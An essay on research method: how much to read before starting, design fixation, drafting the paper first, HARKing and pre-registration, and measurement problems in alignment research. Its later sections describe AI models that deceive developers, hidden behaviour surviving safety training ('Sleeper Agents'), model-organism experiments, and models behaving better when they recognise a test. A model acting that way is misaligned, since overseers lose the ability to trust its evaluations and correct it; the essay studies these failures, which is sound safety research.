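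Schulman advises people early in their careers to split their reading time about evenly between textbooks and papers. He thinks most students give up textbooks too soon. A conference paper typically has one main new idea and a background section too short to learn from, and readers may spend longer on its notation than on the idea. A good textbook presents decades of ideas in a sensible order and with consistent notation. He also recommends the introductions and conclusions of doctoral theses, where an expert gives an overview of the field. The middle chapters of a machine learning thesis are less useful for this because they are usually papers the author has already published.

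He also wants beginners to reimplement published methods, because the published score gives them quick feedback. Suppose someone invents a new complaint classifier and gets 84% accuracy. They can't tell whether the method is limited or a bug is lowering its accuracy. If they were reproducing a classifier with a published accuracy of 90%, they would know that something was missing and could keep looking. But the published score isn't always a fair target. Even with reasonable effort, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues couldn't reproduce most of the recommender methods they examined, and a beginner who picked one of those might wrongly blame their own code.

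Reading also prevents duplication, and longer projects justify more reading for this purpose. Suppose a project would take 30 days, there is a 20% chance that someone has already done it, and a search would find any earlier work 80% of the time. The search would save an average of 0.2 × 0.8 × 30 = 4.8 days. Two days of searching would be worthwhile, but two weeks would not, unless the researcher also learned something useful from it.

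### The case for thinking first

When asked after his 1986 talk how much effort should go into library work, Hamming said it depended on the field. He then described a very clever colleague at Bell Labs who read everything and could supply references on any subject. Hamming had predicted that no scientific effect would ever be named after the colleague, because people who constantly read others' work come to think the way those others did. He said many creative people get the problem reasonably clear and then refuse to look at any answers until they have thought through how they would solve it, or how they could change it slightly into the right problem.

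This one anecdote is weak evidence, because most scientists who read very little don't have an effect named after them either. But at least one other eminent scientist has given the same advice as Hamming. In The Transmitter's *On the importance of reading (just not too much)*, a neuroscientist recalls a Nobel laureate telling her, when she was just starting her lab, that she read "too much" of the literature.

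Another argument for thinking first is that a young field may be asking the wrong question or measuring the wrong thing, and readers absorb these choices along with the results. For example, researchers judged sparse autoencoders by their reconstruction error. But the DeepMind team that exposed the weakness of that measure, by trying practical tasks instead, knew the literature well and had added to it. The example therefore supports testing a field's usual measure more than it supports avoiding its papers.

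### What happens when people see an example first

Psychologists call it fixation when one idea blocks others. In *The Constraining Effects of Initial Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Smith describes the best-known experiments on fixation in design, which he and Jansson published in 1991. They asked engineering students to design a bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people or a cheap spill-proof coffee cup. Half the students first saw a sample design. Both groups produced the same number of ideas, but those who had seen the sample were far more likely to use its features, including its flaws. The sample measuring cup lacked a necessary overflow device, and students who saw it tended to leave the device out too. The sample coffee cup had a mouthpiece and a leaky straw, and students who saw it still included these features even though the instructions pointed out their faults and prohibited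 both. Professional engineers also showed the effect.

People can also become fixated on a method they found themselves. In Luchins's water-jar puzzles, they have to measure out a target amount of water using three jars of known size. The first several puzzles all have the solution *B* − *A* − 2*C*. Later ones have a simpler solution, *A* − *C*, and in the last of the three puzzles below the old formula fails:

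| Puzzle | Jar *A* | Jar *B* | Jar *C* | Target | *B* − *A* − 2*C* | *A* − *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 8 | 35 | 3 | 21 | 21 | 5 |
| Late | 14 | 36 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Last | 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 42 | 25 |

*Computer-based ‘mental set’ tasks* (Neroni, Vasconcelos and Crilly) reports that most people kept using the long formula when the short one would do, and many said that the puzzle with only the short solution was impossible. People who had not done the earlier puzzles solved it quickly. Expert chess players similarly missed a three-move checkmate when a more familiar five-move one was available, but found it when the familiar one was not.

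Knowing about design doesn't seem to stop people from copying an example they have seen. Linsey, Tseng and colleagues (2010), in *A Study of Design Fixation, Its Mitigation and Perception in Engineering Design*, tested 31 people at a workshop, most of them academics who taught or studied engineering design. They had 45 minutes to think of ways to shell peanuts in places without electricity. Twelve of them first saw a petrol-driven press that crushed the shells but didn't separate out the nuts. These twelve had fewer ideas than the nine who saw no example, and more of their designs used petrol engines. They only partly noticed the example's influence. Ten others saw the same press along with analogies, a list of energy sources and other prompts, and copied less of it. With such small groups, some of these differences could be due to chance.

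### How robust is the effect?

Replications have had less clear results. In *Fixation effects*, Purcell, Williams and colleagues (1993) found clear fixation only when designers from the original discipline saw the original example, and no effect otherwise. This may be because people copy an example more readily when it relies on principles they already know. If so, a machine learning paper might fixate a machine learning researcher more than a biology paper would.

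Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015), in *Fixation or inspiration?*, combined 43 design studies. People who saw examples copied more from them and produced fewer categories of ideas, as expected from the 1991 experiments. But their ideas were more novel, and quality tended to be higher when people copied more. These benefits were greater when the examples were fewer and less common. This suggests reading two or three unusual papers before starting rather than 20 standard ones, although the analysis covered design examples, not research papers.

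It is also unclear whether warnings help. They did not work in the coffee cup problem, but Linsey and colleagues cite a later experiment with the same examples in which suitable instructions removed the effect. Howard, Maier and colleagues (2013) gave the 1991 problems to 12 teams of master's students and found that teams copied less after learning about fixation.

Even the cause is uncertain. *Exposure effects in design idea generation* considers whether the results reflect unconscious conformity or only sampling probability. It also points out that most people take longer to solve puzzles with a misleading hint but eventually find the answer. Neroni and colleagues add that open-ended design tasks make it hard to tell whether people overlooked an option or deliberately avoided it.

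### From peanut shellers to research

The experiments show that seeing one solution can shift the ideas people have over the next hour or so. That is a narrower claim than Hamming's, which was about how years of reading affect a whole career. The University of Cambridge Department of Engineering's *Thinking inside the box* says little is known about fixation even in professional design projects, which have long timescales, experienced teams and conflicting objectives.

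Researchers also get feedback that most participants in these experiments did not. Building and testing a design helps engineering students find and remove the flaws they copied, and a machine learning researcher can often test an idea the same day. Testing helps less with an idea that never occurred to anyone. If every paper on a problem fine-tunes a large network, a researcher may get good results from fine-tuning and never try a two-word search.

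The experiments also don't show that knowing less would help. A chess novice wouldn't know the familiar five-move checkmate, but would probably miss the three-move one too. Smith himself says people usually shouldn't reject prior knowledge, because most discoveries depend on it.

### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones calls the opposite problem the burden of knowledge. As a field accumulates results, newcomers have to learn more before they can contribute, so they train for longer, specialize more narrowly and rely more on colleagues. Skipping the reading doesn't avoid this problem, because most of the easy ideas in an old field are already in the literature.

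Hamming estimated that knowledge had doubled about every 17 years since Newton's time, and said scientists had coped by specializing. At that rate, there would be 20 doublings in the next 340 years and about a million specialties for each existing one. He didn't believe this could happen, and expected the growth of knowledge to bring itself to a halt until people had different tools. He thought future generations would value books that leave out what isn't essential.

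His estimate also helps explain why a field's age matters. With a doubling time of 17 years, half of everything known is less than 17 years old. In a field that doubles every two years, seven-eighths of it is less than six years old. Little of that will have reached a textbook, and other researchers will have had less time to find the mistakes. Reading is therefore quicker in a young field but less reliable. Chan's failed project with Bayesian neural networks, for example, relied on such papers.

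Researchers in a young field can still rediscover known results, because the answer may be in an older field. For example, Steinhardt's rule for ordering the steps of a project was already known in the 1960s. Rediscovering it takes little work, since the derivation is only a few lines long. But someone who only derived the rule could easily miss the work in the testing and search literature on steps that depend on each other.

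Hamming's most extreme experiment in not reading came after he had mastered a subject, so he had knowledge to draw on that a beginner would lack. He had helped to develop error-correcting codes, and once they were well established, he stopped reading papers about them to force himself to do something new. He thought researchers should make a significant move within their broad field about every seven years, before they ran out of ideas.

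### Three compromises

A researcher can make a short attempt before reading. Suppose the company wants to catch complaints in a language for which it has no labelled messages. Someone could spend a day listing possible approaches and trying the quickest, then search for earlier work. If others have already tried one of the approaches, the rest are still available. With the figures above, the attempt wastes a day only if the search finds that someone has already done the project, so the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.16 days. Some experimental evidence supports this order. Linsey and colleagues cite a study in which information without an obvious resemblance to the problem helped people only after they had started working on the problem.

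People's purpose in reading also matters. Hamming read less to find solutions than to learn what the problems were. Others read for methods. Schulman's favourite textbooks include one on numerical optimization and one on information theory, which provide tools for many problems without suggesting an answer to any particular one. The papers closest to a project carry the greatest risk of fixation, but they are also the most likely to show that the project has already been done, which is a reason to read them after the short attempt and before the main experiments.

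Asking someone who knows the field is often faster than reading or thinking first. Hamming regularly visited a colleague's office to ask questions, and he avoided people he called "sound absorbers", who agreed with everything and added nothing. A good adviser can name the few papers that matter and describe unpublished failures. The adviser may also pass on the field's usual way of seeing the problem, so it is better to ask whether anyone has tried an idea before asking how the adviser would do it.

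### What AI search changes

As of 2026, AI tools can search the web, read dozens of papers and write a survey with references in minutes. They can also find related work from a plain description of an idea, even when that work uses different terms, which helps when the answer is in another field. A literature search is therefore worthwhile even for a project of a few days.

A search that finds no earlier work is still only as informative as it is thorough. If there is a 20% chance that earlier work exists and the tool would find it 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 5%. If the tool would find it only half the time, the chance is still about 11%. No tool can find a failed experiment that nobody wrote up, and a survey based on unreliable papers will repeat their errors. The references also need checking, because language models sometimes invent them or misreport their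 contents.

Easy search also tempts researchers to look up the answer first. They can avoid this by first asking the tool only about open problems and available data, then describing their own approach and asking who has tried it. The experiments described here used pictures, puzzles and chess positions, so new ones are needed to test whether an AI-written survey can fixate its readers as a sample design can. Reading a survey also doesn't replace the practice that Schulman recommends, because someone can read a clear summary of an algorithm and still be unable to tell whether their own version of it has a bug.

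## Does writing the paper first help?

Peyton Jones's (2015) talk *How to write a great research paper* recommends writing the paper before doing the research, whereas most researchers do the research first. Peyton Jones, a computer scientist best known for his work on the programming language Haskell, argues that a draft forces researchers to be clear, shows them what they don't yet understand and gives other people something to criticize. In an abstract for the talk, he calls writing "a way to do great research" as well as a way to report it. According to Konat's summary of the talk, people who write last may discover that weeks or months of programming were misdirected. Jason Eisner, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, gives similar advice in *Write the Paper First*.

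Peyton Jones starts with the list of contributions and wants each one to be refutable. "We have used WizWoz in practice", about an imaginary system, is too vague to be wrong. He would rather read that someone built a text editor with WizWoz and that the code was half the length of the Java version. The author then finds the evidence for each claim and refers to it in the introduction. If a claim has no evidence, the project needs another experiment, and it may not need an experiment that supports none of the claims.

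### Where Nanda starts

In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025), Nanda also builds a paper around one to three specific claims, ideally with one to three key experiments for each. But he assumes most of the research is already done. He suggests writing down what the project has taught you, showing the list to someone and considering how comfortable you would be defending it. Before writing, he wants researchers to verify every experiment worth mentioning, or at least 75% of them.

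He then expands the claims in stages, from bullet points to outlines of the introduction and the full paper, then figures and finally prose. At the start he asks whether the claim could be false even if the evidence is true. He typically tells the people he supervises to start writing a month before a conference deadline, and says they often notice missing experiments as they write. This partly supports Peyton Jones, since a month may be too short to run those experiments.

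The two also work in different fields. A researcher who designs programming languages can often work out on paper whether an idea makes sense. An interpretability project may start from a vague question, such as what fine-tuning changes inside a model, and nobody can draft its claims until there are some results. But Nanda advises beginners to choose projects with an obvious story, such as whether one method beats another on a particular metric, and it would be easy to write an early draft for those.

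Other advice is to draft only part of the paper early. *When should you stop doing science and start writing a paper?* (2013) recommends starting with the first result, because students who leave writing until the end struggle to decide when they have done enough. *Three-phase Paper Writing* (2017) recommends starting with a thin outline that is easy to change as the project develops, and leaving the abstract until near the end.

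In *How to win a best paper award*, Carlini (2026) says he often writes the conclusion before doing the research, assuming that every experiment will turn out as he hopes. If he has nothing to say beyond repeating the results, he drops the project. Writing the conclusion first takes about an hour and tests whether success would matter, but it doesn't show which experiments to run.

### An abstract with blanks

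Suppose a team wants to prevent emergent misalignment, and thinks that adding some correct advice to the training data might help. It writes this abstract before training anything:

> Fine-tuning a language model on bad advice about cars can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. We added 1,000 correct cooking tips to 6,000 examples of bad car advice. The rate of harmful answers fell from __% to __%. Developers can therefore prevent this problem by adding correct advice.

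The draft has several gaps besides the missing numbers. The team assumes the result by writing "fell" and needs to set a threshold for "prevent." In the last sentence, the team credits the correct cooking tips, but any extra text might have diluted the bad car advice. To check this, the team needs a control with 1,000 neutral product descriptions in place of the tips. The model might also give fewer harmful answers because it learned less of the car advice, so the team has to measure how much it learned.

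The results table now looks like this:

| Training data | Harmful answers to unrelated questions | Bad answers about cars |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | __% | __% |
| Bad car advice | __% | __% |
| Bad car advice and cooking tips | __% | __% |
| Bad car advice and product descriptions | __% | __% |

The team plans to collect 1,000 answers from each model. If 20% are harmful, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, not counting variation between training runs. The team decides to train each model with three seeds, and to claim an effect only if the rate falls by at least ten points with every seed.

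Suppose bad car advice alone gives a rate of 20%, and all the fine-tuned models give equally bad answers about cars. The team can write the conclusion for each of three possible outcomes in advance:

| Rate with cooking tips | Rate with product descriptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | The cooking tips reduce harmful answers, and dilution doesn't explain it |
| 5% | 6% | Extra text reduces harmful answers, with no sign that correct advice matters |
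| 19% | 20% | Adding 1,000 cooking tips has no large effect |

Without the control, the first two outcomes would have looked the same, and the team would have recommended correct advice in both cases.

### Experiments that wouldn't change the text

The team had also planned four other experiments, and can now ask whether any result from them would change the paper:

- A plot of the models' activations might look interesting, but the conclusions would be the same whatever it showed. The team drops it.
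- Separate runs with baking tips and grilling tips wouldn't affect a claim about cooking tips in general. The team drops these too.
- A run with 4,000 cooking tips matters mainly if 1,000 have no large effect, so it can wait.
- Scoring the answers with a second judge model could move the result across the ten-point threshold. Gupta and colleagues found that the choice of judge can make a large difference, so the team keeps this one.

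Decision theorists have a formula for this, the value of information. If *u*(*a*) is how good it would be to publish text *a*, an experiment with possible outcomes *o* is worth

*V* = Σₒ *P*(*o*) maxₐ E[*u*(*a*) | *o*] − maxₐ E[*u*(*a*)].

The first part is the expected value of choosing the text after seeing the outcome, and the second is the value of choosing it now. If the same text is best after every outcome, *V* is zero.

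Suppose publishing a true claim earns 1 point, publishing a false one loses 3 and leaving the claim out scores 0. Publishing makes sense only if the claim is more than 75% likely to be true. If the team is 80% sure, publishing now is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. Suppose the team could first run a check that 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones pass. Publishing only if the claim passes would raise the average to 0.76 − 0.04 × 3 = 0.64, so the check is worth 0.44 points. If the team is already 99% sure, a failed check would lower its confidence only to 86%, so it would publish anyway and the check would add nothing.

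A team that is 99% sure may be overconfident, though, and its readers will usually be less sure, so using the readers' probability in this calculation is safer. Checks for bugs are worth keeping even if they never appear in the paper, because a bug could change every number in it.

### Predicting what has already happened

Researchers who have drafted a story know which result would support it. Suppose the cooking tips have no effect, and the team sorts the harmful answers into 12 topics. It finds that harmful answers about money fell, with a p-value of 0.03, and rewrites the introduction to predict this. If the 12 topics are independent, there is a 46% chance that at least one would pass the 5% test by luck. A reader who believes the prediction came first will think the chance was 5%.

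In *HARKing* (1998), the psychologist Norbert Kerr named this practice "hypothesizing after the results are known" and defined it as presenting a hypothesis based on the results as if it had come before them. *The Costs of HARKing*, a post about his paper, compares the practice to a Texas sharpshooter firing at a barn wall, painting targets around the bullet holes and claiming to be a good shot.

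*When Does HARKing Hurt?* distinguishes three practices: inventing a hypothesis to fit the results, finding one in the literature after seeing the results, and leaving out predictions that failed. A machine learning team does the third if it predicts an improvement on ten benchmarks and reports only the six where it occurred. An early draft makes this tempting, because its table may have no row for an inconvenient result.

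Researchers dispute how much harm HARKing does. Kerr conceded that weighing its costs against its benefits is complicated, and *The Costs of HARKing* (Rubin, 2022) challenges the twelve potential costs that Kerr listed. A hypothesis can be true even if someone thought of it after seeing the results. Betley and Evans's team, for example, suspected emergent misalignment only after seeing a model's strange answers. But readers can't judge a result without knowing how many others the researchers looked at. If the cooking team reported all 12 topics and said that it had found the money result by looking through them, readers could give that result less weight. New answers from newly trained models would then provide a fair test.

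Nanda recommends keeping track of which results came before each claim and which came after. He is sceptical of exploratory results with p-values above 0.001 and cites an analysis of 103 attempts to replicate psychology findings. In that analysis, 74% of findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of those between 0.005 and 0.05.

Results can also seem to confirm a prediction that is wrong. In one project, Nanda predicted which algorithm a small network would learn before his team had its main evidence, and the results seemed to support him. Later researchers found that the network was using a different algorithm based on the same branch of mathematics.

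### Pre-registration and registered reports

Pre-registration means recording hypotheses and planned analyses before seeing the data. The cooking team could do this by posting a dated copy of its blank table, its ten-point threshold and its three conclusions on a public site. It could still analyse the 12 topics, but readers would see that it hadn't planned to.

A registered report goes further, because reviewers assess the plan too. *Registered Reports Guidelines* sets out two stages. In the first, researchers submit only an introduction, methods and proposed analyses, and reviewers can ask for changes such as adding a missing control. If the journal accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow it. In the second stage, reviewers read the full paper. The researchers no longer need a positive result to get published, so they have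 less reason to look for one.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis each paper tested was fully or partly supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

The ordinary papers' share is suspicious even without the comparison. If a share *h* of hypotheses are true, tests detect a real effect with probability *w*, and false hypotheses pass 5% of the time, the expected share of positive results is

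*hw* + 0.05(1 − *h*).

With *w* at 80%, this share can't exceed 80%, even if every hypothesis is true. A share of 44% would mean that about 52% of the hypotheses were true. Counting partial support raises the share somewhat, but 96% still suggests that many failed predictions were never published, or that the researchers changed their predictions afterwards.

The gap between the two groups is harder to interpret because they may have tested different kinds of hypotheses. Many registered reports are replications, which researchers often attempt because they doubt the original finding. An early special issue, introduced in *Registered Reports*, consisted of 15 articles with replications of important results in social psychology. Researchers may also choose the format when they expect a negative result that would otherwise be hard to publish. Scheel and colleagues found their ordinary papers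 by searching for the phrase "test the hypothesis", so the sample may not represent psychology as a whole.

Pre-registration without the guarantee of publication seems to do less. Researchers matched 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that weren't pre-registered. About 69% of results were positive in the pre-registered studies and 68% in the others. The pre-registered studies had larger samples (a median of 216 participants compared with 116), which could have raised their share of positive results, but adjusting for sample size barely changed it. The guarantee may matter more than the written plan. The comparison with studies that had the guarantee isn't exact, though, because this study counted results throughout each paper instead of only the first hypothesis.

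### Trying it in machine learning

NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, hosted workshops on pre-registration in 2020 and 2021. Researchers submitted proposals, and reviewers judged the idea and the planned experiments before anyone ran them. The format has not become common in machine learning.

Preregistration is also harder to enforce in machine learning. A psychologist who registers a study of 200 people usually has to recruit them afterwards, but a machine learning researcher can train a model overnight, see the result, and register it as a prediction the next morning. Many benchmarks are public, so the researcher may have seen the data or other people's scores. Plans also tend to change after a pilot reveals a bad learning rate or a faulty scoring rule.

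But machine learning researchers can often generate new data easily, so an informal version is practical. The cooking team could run pilots with one seed, save the blank abstract and thresholds in its dated project records, and then train with three new seeds. It should keep the original draft and report any changes. This would help an honest team notice when it was rewriting its predictions, though it wouldn't stop a dishonest one.

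### When to start drafting

Nobody seems to have tested whether researchers who draft the paper first do better work. The case for drafting first rests on experienced researchers' accounts and on examples like this one, where writing a few sentences revealed a missing control before the team had trained a model. Because it takes so little effort, an abstract with the results left blank is worth writing whenever someone can state a claim and say which results would count against it.

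Writing the abstract first works poorly for open exploration, because the researcher doesn't yet know which results to leave blanks for. An abstract for the study that led Evans's team to emergent misalignment would have had no blank for whom a model would invite to dinner, and a team that kept only the experiments its draft needed might never have asked. Nanda also warns that thinking about a conference paper from the start can lead people to choose questions because they look good. During exploration, he suggests keeping a document of the most interesting results instead. The researcher can write the abstract once one of those results suggests a claim, and should test that claim on data they haven't yet looked at.

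## Which of these habits hold in alignment research, where success is hard to measure?

Testing a claim on new data helps only if the data measure what the claim is about. This is easy for the complaint classifier. People mostly agree on what a complaint is, so accuracy is a sensible metric. If the classifier misses a complaint, the customer will probably write again, and the company can correct the mistake. The classifier gives the same answer whether a message comes from a customer or a test set, and next year's messages will look much like this year's.

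The usual advice assumes that researchers agree on a metric, that failures are visible and can be corrected, that the system doesn't react to being tested, and that present cases resemble later ones. Any of these assumptions can fail in alignment research.

### Choosing the best score

In *50 Years of Data Science*, the statistician David Donoho credits much of machine learning's success to what he calls the common task framework. Organizers publish a training dataset and a task, teams compete, and a referee scores every entry on test data the teams can't see. Researchers can then compare methods without having to trust each other's judgment. This works well when the score closely measures what people want, such as fewer errors in transcribed speech. Nobody has a comparable score for whether an AI system will behave as people intend, so alignment researchers rely on proxies.

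Suppose a researcher tries 100 training methods and keeps the one with the best score. Each score is the sum of the method's true quality and measurement error, which are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2. The best of 100 draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is 2.51 × √2, or about 3.5. Quality and error have the same variance, so on average each contributes half of the winner's score, and the winner's expected true quality is only about 1.8.

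| Methods tried | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Best true quality available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The winner is still better after a longer search, because normally distributed errors are rarely extreme. But if 1% of methods also exploit a loophole that adds 10 points to the score and nothing to the quality, any such method will almost certainly win. The winner's expected quality is then about 1.0 with 10 methods and 0.8 with 100, so searching longer makes the result worse.

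Repeating the test removes only the errors that change from run to run, so it doesn't help if the benchmark measures the wrong thing. With 100 methods, averaging two benchmarks with independent errors would raise the winner's true quality from 1.8 to about 2.0, but adding a second benchmark with the same fault as the first wouldn't raise it.

### What safety benchmarks measure

Even well-known safety benchmarks can measure something other than safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined 12 capability benchmarks into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. They compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. The rank correlation is 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

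| Benchmark (higher scores are safer) | What it is meant to test | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing what is morally acceptable | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding biased assumptions | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

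For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.82 between the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admissions tests. A developer could therefore train a larger model and present its higher ETHICS score as safety progress, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. More capable models were also more sycophantic.

A benchmark's stated aim was a poor guide to the result. Calibration, for instance, is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Across language models, one common calibration measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another had a correlation of only 0.20.

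If greater capability alone raises a benchmark's score, a higher score is weak evidence that a new safety technique works. The property the benchmark measures may still be important, and a low correlation with capability isn't enough to make a benchmark good.

Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but later work has found similar problems. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as refusal or bias, often ranked the models quite differently, and some pairs were negatively correlated. Benchmarks in which a language model grades free-form answers tended to agree with each other, even when they were supposed to measure different concepts. Adding a second benchmark may not remove this kind of shared error. The main patterns held for models released both before and after October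 2024. Desai and colleagues caution that a concept such as bias may have several distinct parts, in which case weak agreement doesn't mean the benchmarks are badly made.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models and concluded that eight safety benchmarks measured three separate abilities. Models that did well on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test that penalizes needless refusals, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Averaging the scores could give the same result for a model that refuses too much and one that refuses too little.

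### The dispute over trial and error

Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, argues that if this works for AI alignment, humanity will probably survive. Most of the danger is therefore in cases where it doesn't, so he thinks researchers should focus on those. Two familiar examples are a sudden jump in capability and an AI that deceives its developers, but he also describes less dramatic ones.

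Efforts to reduce visible problems sometimes hide problems instead of fixing them. Wentworth imagines an executive who pays programmers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard, and the programmers respond by making the software fail silently. He thinks training on human ratings has a similar effect, because it removes the mistakes that raters notice and leaves the ones they overlook.

People may also not know what to look for. In another of his examples, an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that works as promised, but nobody asks whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but its harm took decades to become clear.

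Some goals are also hard to reach by trial and error. In an example Wentworth quotes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, someone can find out by experiment how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help Bob decide whether he should.

A reply, *Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022), argues that researchers can make trial and error more likely to work. They can develop safer ways to contain and test AI systems, and keep some checks out of training so that the system never learns to pass them. It argues that this work is likely to achieve more than attempting a solution without experiments, because solving a major scientific problem that way at the first attempt is almost impossible.

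To illustrate the disagreement with invented numbers, suppose trial and error has a 60% chance of working, and the chance of survival is 90% if it works and 10% if it doesn't. The total risk is then 42 percentage points, and 36 of them come from cases where trial and error fails, which is where Wentworth expects most of the risk to be. Raising the chance of survival in those cases from 10% to 12% would reduce the total risk by 0.8 points, while raising the chance that trial and error works from 60% to 62% would reduce it by 1.6 points. So the reply can be right about what to work on even if Wentworth is right about where most of the risk lies. The better choice depends on which improvement is easier to achieve, and neither side has measured that.

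The dispute continues. In October 2025, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* asked whether developers could start with an AI that accepts correction in familiar situations and work carefully towards one that always does.

Researchers can also respond to hidden failures by creating some deliberately. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), by researchers at Anthropic, proposes building models with known faults and studying them. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Evan Hubinger compares this to giving mice a disease in order to understand it.

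In one proposed experiment, researchers prompt a model to say it hates the user and explain in the prompt that a tag will mark each conversation as training or deployment. They train the model to be helpful and harmless in conversations tagged as training, then change the tag to deployment and see whether it goes back to saying it hates the user. The model also has a private scratchpad that doesn't affect its reward, so the researchers can read its reasoning without having trained that reasoning to look harmless.

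How much such an experiment shows depends on how realistic it is. If researchers train a model to misbehave and it does, they have shown only that the behaviour is possible. If the misbehaviour appears under normal training, or even under training designed to prevent it, they have evidence that it could happen in practice. "Sleeper Agents" found that standard safety training sometimes failed to remove hidden behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into models. This revealed a weakness in safety training, but not how often such behaviour would arise without deliberate training.

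Model organisms partly address Wentworth's concern about hidden problems, because researchers know what they planted and can check whether a method finds it. They are less useful for problems like the one in the fusion generator example, because researchers can't plant a fault they haven't thought of.

### When a model recognizes the test

Reading more test transcripts doesn't help if the model behaves differently outside the test. According to *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), safety benchmarks rest on the unstated assumption that models behave the same way in both settings.

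Many models can distinguish tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of six models. In every model, the best probe separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUC above 0.7, where guessing would score 0.5. The activations therefore contain this information, but that doesn't show that it affects behaviour. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 result is better evidence of an effect, because the model misbehaved more often when researchers suppressed its evaluation awareness.

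The rule of three can show how much evidence this costs. Suppose a model recognizes a share *a* of tests and behaves perfectly in all of those. If *n* independent transcripts are clean, and the reader would have noticed any fault, the upper limit on its misbehaviour in ordinary use is about

3 / (*n*(1 − *a*)).

With 300 clean transcripts, the limit is 1% if the model recognizes none of the tests, 5% if it recognizes 80% of them, and 20% if it recognizes 95%. If it recognizes every test, clean transcripts set no limit, however many there are.

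In practice nobody knows *a*. Researchers can count the transcripts where a model writes that it may be in a test, but a model might recognize a test without mentioning it. Excluding the transcripts that do mention a test can also bias the sample. Extreme scenarios may be both easier to recognize as tests and more likely to provoke misbehaviour, so the remaining scenarios would be too mild.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model said too often that it was being tested. The evaluator treated the tests as inconclusive, which is more accurate than counting good behaviour as a pass.

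A lower rate of such remarks wouldn't necessarily make the tests reliable. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that the overall rate is a poor guide because models can have different ideas about what a test is for, and these ideas affect their behaviour differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* studied 37 open models and asked whether they recognize tests as such or only react to their format. If they only react to the format, rewriting the prompts could change the result without making the models safer.

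### From today's models to later ones

Researchers who want to make future AI safe have to experiment on current models, and they often use small ones to save time. But some failures depend on abilities that small models lack. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* notes that Claude and GPT-4 could mostly explain why a misaligned model might pretend to be aligned, while earlier models mostly could not. A model that can't follow this reasoning is unlikely to act on it, so its good behaviour is little evidence that more capable models will behave well.

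Suppose there is a 30% chance that a failure will appear in a large model. If it will, there is a 10% chance of seeing it in a small model too. If it won't, there is still a 2% chance of seeing something similar in the small model by accident. Not seeing the failure in the small model lowers the 30% only to about 28%. Seeing it is much stronger evidence and raises the chance to about 68%.

Size can also change how common a known failure is. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, only two very large open models consistently developed emergent misalignment after training on insecure code. Sycophancy got worse with capability in the models Ren and colleagues studied. Evaluation awareness also seems to increase with size, so tests may become less reliable as models become more dangerous.

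Testing at several sizes helps here too, but the results are weak evidence about a model with a new ability or a different kind of training.

### When there is something to optimize

These problems don't affect all alignment research equally. In an essay on automating the field, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three types of work by how people evaluate them. "Number go up" research, such as reducing a model's measured rate of sycophancy, is the easiest to evaluate. Ordinary empirical science is harder, because people have to interpret the experiments, but scientists have a good record of doing so. Conceptual research, such as identifying new threats or judging an overall safety strategy before anyone can test it, is the hardest. People can only think and argue about it, and Carlsmith points out that disagreements in similar fields, like philosophy, tend to persist.

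He calls this picture highly simplified. The benchmark studies also show that it is easier to tell whether a score increased than whether the increase is meaningful.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how well AI agents could mitigate alignment failures when they had numbers to optimize. Their August study covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and reward hacking. For each, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model, with about 30 minutes of training per method. The agents could see each other's results but not the benchmark questions.

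The agents optimized three to five benchmarks per failure. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(trained score − untrained score) / (perfect score − untrained score).

If the untrained model scores 40% and the trained one 70%, the method has closed half the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions across benchmarks, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored 0. An ordinary average would have given it 53%. The evaluators also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or instruction-following.

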